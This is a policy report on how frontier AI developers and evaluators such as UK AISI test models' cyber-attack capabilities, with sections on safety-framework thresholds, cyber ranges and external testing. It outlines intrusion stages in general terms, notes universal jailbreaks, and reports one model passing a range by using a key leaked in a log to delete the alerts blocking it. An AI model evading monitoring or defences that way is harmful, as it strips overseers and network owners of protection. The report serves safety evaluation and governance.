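# Cyber capability evaluations under frontier AI safety frameworks, and the use of third-party cyber ranges

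## What is being tested, by whom and why

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has one. The companies run some of the tests themselves, and third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations, run others. Developers publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

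The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023. Its researchers had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Irregular is a private security company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, including OpenAI's.

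### One skill, two uses

Finding a security flaw in a program takes the same work whether the finder then fixes it or exploits it. Cyber capability is therefore dual-use, and the cybersecurity category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help with tools and operations for both defence and offence. A company that releases a model gives this capability to defenders and attackers alike. It cannot easily tell them apart afterwards, because a request to look for flaws in code reads much the same from a security team as from an attacker.

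That makes safeguards hard to design. Safeguards prevent harmful use or harmful action by training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with classifiers, monitoring, and limiting who gets access. AISI notes that some kinds of misuse may be easier to block because the capabilities involved have few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity capabilities have many, so blocking too much deprives defenders of a useful tool, while blocking too little helps attackers. How much blocking is justified depends on how good the model is at attacking, which a developer can learn only by testing it.

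Safeguards can also be bypassed. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they had examined. In two tests on biological misuse, six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other's. AISI therefore claims only that safeguards delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain and widespread. Defenders can use that delay to prepare, but only once they know the ability exists.

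Models' cyber ability has grown quickly. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models succeeded at about half. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a defended, simulated company network without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

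### If the model can, then the developer must

A safety framework turns the worry into a conditional promise. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development until they are. The level of ability that triggers the promise is the capability threshold. Frameworks also set a point, Z, by which the safeguards must be ready. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

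The idea of frontier AI safety frameworks developed in 2023 at METR, a non-profit evaluator then called ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy on 19 September of that year and compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling their products. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and cyberoffence was among the threats those frameworks most often covered.

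The approach was attractive partly for political reasons. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that people who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry premature can both accept a rule that takes effect only when a test finds a dangerous capability. But such a rule depends almost entirely on the tests. METR required that the evaluations be "sufficiently accurate", and it was not sure that anyone could build measures that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Karnofsky's partial remedy is a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

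### How an intrusion proceeds

Cyber evaluators often report how many steps of an attack a model completed, but that number means little unless readers know what an attack consists of. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American contractor Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final objective.

An attacker might target a firm with a few hundred office laptops, some servers, and a research department whose files a rival wants. He starts outside the firm's network and gathers what he can about its systems. Then he takes control of one machine, which may have no value in itself, and makes sure his access will survive a restart. From there he tries to find out which other machines he can reach, which accounts exist, and where the research files might be.

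The account the attacker has captured probably belongs to an ordinary employee and gives him little access. So he looks for credentials, such as passwords, and for a way to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation). Better credentials let him move to a second machine and then a third (lateral movement), and he explores and collects again on each. His objective may be the research files, but often it is control of the domain, the central system that controls who can log in where, because whoever runs the domain can reach almost everything attached to it.

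Real attacks are long because the middle stages repeat. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, describes them as involving dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and taking human experts from many hours to weeks.

A long attack requires higher reliability at each step than a short one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets one try at each and succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 72%. A small improvement in individual skills can therefore show up as a sudden jump in completed attacks. This calculation is only an illustration, since a model can usually retry a failed step. On a monitored network, though, each failed try gives defenders a chance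 to notice, so retries are less risky in a test without defenders than they would be in a real attack.

### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

Attackers move through a network by stealing credentials and exploiting vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. Once the maintainers learn of a software flaw, they can issue a patch, and then only machines without the patch are at risk. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers do not know about, so there is no patch to install. Zero-days matter so much in the frameworks because even an organisation that installs every update on time is exposed to them.

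An exploit is working code or input that uses a flaw to gain access or control. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and many flaws crash a program without giving anyone control of it. Evaluators can measure the two skills separately. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed a model named Kimi K3, using ExploitBench as one of their measures. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench starts from a given vulnerability and tests whether the model can develop a complete exploit. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can build exploits, but not that it would have found the flaws unaided.

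A hardened target is a system with current patches and protective measures switched on, though systems can be hardened to different degrees. Zero Energy, the simulated network that the two OpenAI models took over, had a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for and blocks suspicious activity. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had no security team on watch, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the patches dated from before September 2026. Whether such a network counts as hardened matters because OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold "hardened" ones.

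### From questions to real software

Evaluators have to use substitutes for the most informative test, which would be letting a model attack real organisations and counting the break-ins. The more realistic the substitute, the more it costs to build and run.

Knowledge questions take the least effort to run. The evaluator asks the model about security, either by hand or from a fixed set of questions, and marks the answers. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models this way in a chat window. Karnofsky, using biological weapons as his worked example, explains that a model that does badly on simple tests is unlikely to manage the task that causes concern, because the tests are easier than the task. A good score doesn't show that the model can do the task, since it may be able to describe an attack but not carry one out, or the answers may have been in its training data.

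A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the string, so scoring is automatic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite has 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills that include cryptography, attacks on websites, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

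Such high scores make it harder to tell strong models apart, and CTFs had other weaknesses from the start, because each one tests a skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that they are unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing the monitoring a real attacker would have to get past. AISI began by adapting public CTFs and then built its own environments.

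Those environments are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines where a model can attempt an attack of many linked steps and evaluators can score how far it gets. A range tests whether the model can keep a plan going, use what it found on one machine to attack another, and recover from dead ends. Ranges differ in what they leave out. AISI describes its ranges, as they stood in July 2026, as chains of vulnerabilities arranged by experts, starting after the attacker has gained access to the network. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On that basis, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy, a later range, has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route, so a model has to find its own way in.

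The most realistic tests use real software in a laboratory. The evaluator installs a product that people use on isolated machines and sets the model to find and exploit flaws in it. A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is about as direct a proof of ability as a test can give, since the model cannot have memorised it. Failure is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. If the model succeeds, the evaluator must tell the software's maintainers before anyone else, because the flaw also exists on other people's computers. Even these tests leave out an organisation's staff, forgotten machines and security team, so a model that can exploit the program may not get through the rest of an intrusion.

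### The chain from threshold to release

The framework sets a threshold by describing a dangerous ability, and evaluators choose a test to stand in for that ability. Someone then infers from the test result whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

The evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show that strong test results can leave a model's capability level unsettled. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that its preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. At that point it had shown neither that the model had Critical capability nor that it lacked it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities and could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not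 extend to fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the model had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Help Net Security, called that a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

These findings are compatible because they come from different targets, none of which quite matches the hardened real-world systems that the threshold concerns. AISI also ran its tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure capability, but it does not show what a member of the public could get the released model to do. A decision therefore also needs evidence on the safeguards, and someone to weigh both kinds of evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model requires, the company's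 leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

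## The cyber capabilities that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold for offensive cyber capability, while Anthropic's sets thresholds only for other dangers. Whether a framework has a cyber threshold determines what evaluators test for and what happens when a model succeeds.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, which Meta's framework partly inspired. Two of them shape the cyber thresholds. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be "net new", meaning that without frontier AI it would not be possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Harm from a model that lets hackers do what they already do a thousand times more cheaply might be net new, but harm from one that only repeats what they do is not.

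Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by automating operations end to end against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, roughly those a real attacker could use. The concern at this level is that attacks people already carry out would need fewer skilled people, so their volume could grow and the balance between attackers and defenders could shift.

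Critical also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that a model with tools can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that a model can devise and execute novel attack strategies, end to end, against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. At this level, OpenAI fears a new kind of threat, such as a single actor breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

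At High, OpenAI's main requirement is safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It also requires security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions nobody asked for, when it uses the model on a large scale internally. It requires the misalignment safeguards because a model that can evade OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could stop the company from tracking any other risk.

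At the Critical level, the rule is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. As of April 2025, it had not specified them. OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, but it did not stop all work on the model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused Astra training and testing that did not meet stricter isolation rules and let compliant work continue. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

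The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which classed the model as Critical, described OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards even for internal deployment. This is a weaker commitment than a halt. The framework allows OpenAI to move from a halt to safeguards once it has specified a Critical standard, so the change is consistent with the framework if the August controls amount to such a standard. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. Its November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

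OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Its cyber Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly, although Tier 2 also specifies that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. The harm it covers starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's figures are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability descriptions are nearly identical even though the financial figures differ a hundredfold, which suggests that neither framework's harm figures had much influence on where OpenAI set the capability thresholds.

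### Anthropic's missing row

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) has a table of four capability thresholds, none of which is for cyber. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Another covers AI systems with the access and autonomy to commit high-stakes sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research in key domains, above all AI research.

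Anthropic revised the policy three times by the end of May 2026. The change notes for these revisions don't mention a cyber threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over external review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic may still address cyber without giving it a row. It describes the policy as covering only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and separate research. Cyber skill could also come up in the Risk Reports that the policy requires Anthropic to publish every three to six months, which must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards fit together. Cyber skill is also relevant to sabotage, because a model that can break into systems has more opportunities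 to sabotage them.

Anthropic therefore has discretion over how to respond. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, but the table in version 3.0 does not require it to act on a cyber result. When AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, readers could not tell from that table what Anthropic had to do. With an OpenAI model, they could at least have argued about whether the result amounted to High.

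| Policy and level | Cyber capability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Misuse safeguards before external release, misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
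| OpenAI, legal Tiers 2 and 3 | Close to High and Critical, with Tier 2 referring to uplift for small organisations | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None | No measure specific to cyber; Risk Reports assess the overall risk |

### What the words leave open

OpenAI's thresholds take up a few lines each, and an evaluator has to turn single words into test conditions.

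"Hardened" is the most difficult of these terms to define. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its practice network is not a hardened target, because such a target would have defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model if they detected it. On that reading, patches and careful settings are not enough to make a target hardened; it must also be able to react. The difference between the "reasonably hardened" targets of High and the "hardened" ones of Critical is less clear. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI paraphrased High as including zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". Its system card for Astra paraphrases Critical with "well-protected systems", which means the same thing in ordinary English.

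The meaning of "end-to-end" depends on where one considers an attack to start and finish. OpenAI's list of what CTFs fail to measure includes phishing, false identities, behaviour that provides cover, and adaptation to an opponent. On a strict reading, an end-to-end attack would include most of these. Yet OpenAI also describes its practice network as a test of "fully end-to-end" operations, and the AISI ranges that Mythos Preview was tested on began with the attacker already inside the network. A model can therefore complete such an exercise without carrying out the early stages of a real attack.

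One of the Critical conditions requires the attack strategy to be novel. Read literally, this excludes a model that gets through a hardened network using only familiar techniques in a sensible order, even if the victim suffers the same harm. OpenAI explains that novel operations are the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce, and it gives new zero-days as an example. If one new zero-day is enough to make an attack novel, the condition excludes far fewer attacks than the word suggests.

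"Many" refers to the number of systems rather than the number of flaws. This distinction began to matter in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. All of these flaws are in two pieces of software, so whether they amount to "many" systems depends on whether the kernel counts as one system or as a separate system at each bank or hospital that runs it.

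The term "critical systems" is similarly unclear. The controls of a power station surely qualify. A browser is harder to classify because it is on almost every computer, but its failure does not by itself stop anything essential. The dangers OpenAI lists suggest the term means military and industrial systems, but the Astra card's plain-language account of the threshold omits the word "critical".

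That account also loosens "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A model could then qualify even if a person chose the target, restarted a stalled attempt and checked the result. Some loosening is unavoidable, since somebody always sets up the machines and tools. But a test report that mentions only that the model "helped" with an exploit is not enough to decide whether it qualifies under either wording.

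### Two invented models

Suppose a model starts from one captured laptop and, without help, takes over a simulated company network that is unpatched and unmonitored. This does not meet the Critical threshold, because the target is not hardened. It also fails High's condition on whole operations if "reasonably hardened" excludes networks like this one. Whether it meets High's other condition, on vulnerabilities, depends on how the model moved through the network. If it used well-known flaws that the evaluator had planted, it exploited vulnerabilities but discovered none that were new to attackers.

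So on a strict reading, the model falls below High. But thousands of small firms run similar networks, and a model that can attack them all at once has removed a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI introduces its two routes to High with the word "including", so removing a bottleneck in another way may also qualify. This broader reading fits the threshold's purpose better, because the danger OpenAI describes at High is the volume of attacks.

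Suppose a second model finds a zero-day in a popular browser, but a human expert has to turn it into a working exploit. The model misses Critical's condition on zero-days because it has found a zero-day in only one program, it has not produced the exploit, and a person did part of the work. It seems to miss High as well, because High requires automating discovery and exploitation together.

The threshold does not measure how much of the work the expert did, which matters a great deal. Suppose an expert working alone needs 30 days per exploit, 27 to find the flaw and 3 to finish. If a model finds the flaw instead, the expert can produce ten times as many exploits in the same time. If finding the flaw had taken 3 days and finishing 27, the gain would be about 11%. In both cases the model needs an expert to finish, but only in the first does it remove much of a bottleneck, so evaluators should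 report what the expert did and how long it took.

OpenAI's December 2025 paraphrase of the High threshold would classify the browser model differently again. Under the paraphrase, a model is High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, and giving an expert a new browser flaw could well qualify. The framework, published eight months earlier, refers to automating such work, so the same model would fall below its threshold.

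When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it usually treats the model as though it had. This makes the threshold's exact wording somewhat less important, but it requires tests good enough to rule a capability out.

### From High to three tests

To make the High threshold testable, OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either of the two routes. It found that each had required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits that are useful in real operations, automating a goal-directed attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It then paired each skill with a test.

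If severe harm requires all of these skills, a model that clearly lacks one is not High. Having all of them doesn't establish that a model is High, because it might still fail against a real target for some reason the tests missed. OpenAI therefore called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient", both in this card and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

To test exploit discovery, OpenAI used professional-level CTF challenges, chosen so that each required at least two linked exploitation steps. It gave the model a Linux machine with common security tools, ran every challenge 16 times, and scored the model on whether it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI reported that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. However, the challenges were public, and each followed a path its designer had laid out.

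OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 tasks without describing the flaw to the model or showing it the source code. OpenAI's security staff considered these flaws fairly straightforward, so it scored single attempts to measure how often the model failed. The benchmark's drawback is that flaws in web applications matter less to serious attackers than flaws in operating systems.

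The third test was an internal cyber range, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025 with two scenarios and had expanded to fifteen by February 2026. The model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. This rule is generous, since a model that succeeds in 10% of trials would pass about 81% of the time. OpenAI also admits that the range had less clutter than a network in regular use, which makes the right path easier to spot.

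In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the CTFs and on CVE-Bench. OpenAI argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks, and its Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High. Irregular found the model no better than GPT-5, and possibly slightly worse, although its score on OpenAI's own CTFs was nearly three times GPT-5's. The set-up may explain part of this discrepancy, since Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature that lets the model keep working through very long tasks.

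### When a model passed all of them

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. Yet both models did equally well on the CTFs, and the CVE-Bench score rose only from 87% to 90%, which OpenAI called comparable. With 34 tasks, that is a difference of about one task. If CVE-Bench decided the question of consistency, that small difference separated a model that was not High from one that might be. OpenAI gives the scores but not the passing marks, so readers cannot check how close either model came.

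The change was clearer on the range, where the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. In one of them, it had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out its flaw, which earlier models had managed only with hints. It also passed the scenario built around evading endpoint protection at first, but by a route the designers hadn't planned. It found a key they had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts that were blocking it, and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model failed that scenario. Although the exposed key was a flaw in the test, real networks also have keys left in logs, and OpenAI described the behaviour as realistic.

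OpenAI published Irregular's results in the same card. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios with realistic constraints. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Tests designed to rule out High no longer serve that purpose once models pass them. OpenAI removed trivial CTFs in July 2025, later stopped reporting the school and college levels, and kept adding range scenarios. All three tests still appeared in March 2026, when OpenAI reported on GPT-5.4 Thinking. By July, when the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out, OpenAI was treating every model in a new family as High, including the cheapest. The scores can still show which of two models is stronger, but they cannot separate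 High from Critical, because a range without hardened targets and a set of straightforward web flaws include no task that only a Critical model could complete.

A deeper weakness in the inference from past incidents is that the attackers were human. A human team that fails nine times out of ten runs out of time or money, but a model may be able to keep going. If it tried a thousand networks and got into one in ten, it would break into a hundred. Consistency would then be less necessary than OpenAI assumed, and a model that failed the consistency test could still cause severe harm. OpenAI's advisory group may have had something like this in mind in November 2025, when it recommended exploring whether to evaluate routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework.

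### How precise should a threshold be?

Precise thresholds make it harder for a company to change its mind after seeing the result. If it states in advance which test it will run, how often, and with what passing mark, both outsiders and its own staff can check whether it kept its word. Anthropic's earlier, more specific policy is good evidence for this, because it set a testing interval and the size of a safety buffer, which allowed the company to find its own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised.

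Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same review and lengthened the interval from three months to six. The three days had gone into better elicitation, so meeting the deadline would have meant a worse test. Numerical thresholds can also be unclear. Version 3.0 set its threshold for automated research at compressing two years of AI progress into one, and within six weeks Anthropic had to explain that it meant the progress of AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's consistency test might.

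Anthropic argues for the looser approach because AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify now which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using the best evidence available at the time. Its own experience supports this. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold judgement alone.

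The looser approach has advantages for cyber. A CTF suite can go from hard to nearly useless within a year. An argument, unlike a score, can also account for who has access to the model and how quickly defenders patch, both of which affect how dangerous a given skill is.

The company making the argument has a conflict of interest because it also wants to release the model. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem, conceding that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment of risk. It proposes that outsiders judge the arguments. Ideally, regulators would decide which developers must make them and whether they are adequate, with auditors or standards bodies acting as judges in the meantime. This is reasonable, but most of these institutions don't exist yet, and until they do, the flexibility mainly benefits the developer.

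In practice OpenAI also relies on argument more than its thresholds suggest. It sets passing marks in advance for its routine tests, but under the *Frontier Governance Framework* it makes the final decision by a holistic judgement of all the evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments alongside test results in concluding that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI has decided in advance what a model must be able to do, and to which targets, to reach a threshold, but it allows itself some freedom over the evidence. Anthropic allows itself similar freedom for biological weapons and sabotage, though its table at least states what a developer must argue in those areas. The table contains no such statement for cyber, so even a regulator with full powers to judge safety arguments would first have to decide which argument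 to ask for.

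## When outside testing is required, and on what terms

Promises of independent testing often conflate three duties that can exist separately: a developer's duty to test its models, to have an outsider test them, and to have an outsider review its reasoning about the risk. An outside tester runs the model and may find an ability that the developer's staff missed. An outside reviewer only reads the developer's case, so they may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results but can't learn what the model would have done in a better test.

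Before OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as capable of harm as it could, to find out whether a malicious actor could bring the model to High capability in biology or cyber. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, repeating that work would have taken outsiders a lot of resources, so the company instead asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks and recommend improvements. Reviewers can point out that a training method looks too weak, but they can't show how much difference a stronger one would make unless they try it themselves.

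### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires every covered model to go through a set of automated evaluations before deployment. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

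The provisions on outsiders are much looser. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it judges that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Outside stress-testing of safeguards also depends on OpenAI's judgement and on whether high-quality testers are available, though the company says it may seek such tests particularly for models above High. The advisory group "may opt" to hear independent experts on the evidence. Each provision depends on a condition that OpenAI assesses for itself, so a model could reach Critical without the framework requiring OpenAI to let any outsider test it.

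In practice OpenAI has done more than this. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as outside testers. For its o3 model, it gave assessors early versions as well as the launch candidates. But a company can drop a practice it hasn't committed to. The beta version of OpenAI's framework made one team responsible for coordinating third-party auditing, while the section on outsiders in version 2 doesn't mention audits. OpenAI (2026) lists "external expert input" among the subjects of its Frontier Governance Framework, which could cover advice as well as tests.

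Anthropic has made firmer promises about review than about outside testing. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe the company's own evaluations and, only "as appropriate", those conducted by external parties. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A "highly capable" model is one that could take over the work of leading research teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where fast advances could endanger international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic measures this only by the model's effect on AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits too much for an outside reader to meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

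The first of these conditions leaves a gap for cyber. If a model could take over well-defended networks but not double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted Risk Report on it without being required to have it externally reviewed. Version 3.2, from April 2026, narrowed the gap by authorising Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

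Reviewers need experience with evaluations for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such evaluations can mislead. Their revenue, reputation and success must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights make it necessary, and can expect answers to follow-up questions. They must not disclose confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

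All this gives a reviewer access to Anthropic's argument, though not necessarily to the model. The review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board, the reviewer receives it within a week of that, and Anthropic then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Not every release comes with a Risk Report, so a reviewer's comments on a model released just after one report might not appear for about seven months, allowing six months for the next report and up to 37 days for the review. In the meantime, Anthropic itself must explain publicly how a significantly more capable model changes its analysis. It has also promised a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures, which does not cover whether its risk judgements were right.

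Two METR reviews of Anthropic, neither about cyber capability, show what access an outside reviewer can get. In a 2025 pilot, METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check.

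Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for testing models against critical capability levels, including one for cyber. It lets the company decide whether to use outside evaluators.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The requirement that an outsider do this comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, rather than from the Act itself. Companies sign the code voluntarily. Those that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way.

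The code lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether by lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage they can do. Evaluations must meet something like the standards of a scientific experiment. They should measure what they are supposed to, and their results should be reproducible and hold outside the test environment. Testers must also make a state-of-the-art effort to draw out the model's abilities, matching what realistic attackers could achieve. The code does not prescribe a method, so a signatory could assess cyber offence with CTFs, a cyber range or both.

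In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. The first covers a model at least as safe as one already assessed, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A new frontier model with better cyber skills would rarely qualify. The second covers a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and could not find one. A developer using this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its report to the EU's AI Office.

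This second exception is easier to misuse because the developer judges who is qualified and sets the terms of the work. If it offers too little time or demands too much secrecy, good evaluators may decline and the search will fail. A signatory still has to explain to a regulator why no outsider tested its model, which OpenAI's own framework does not require.

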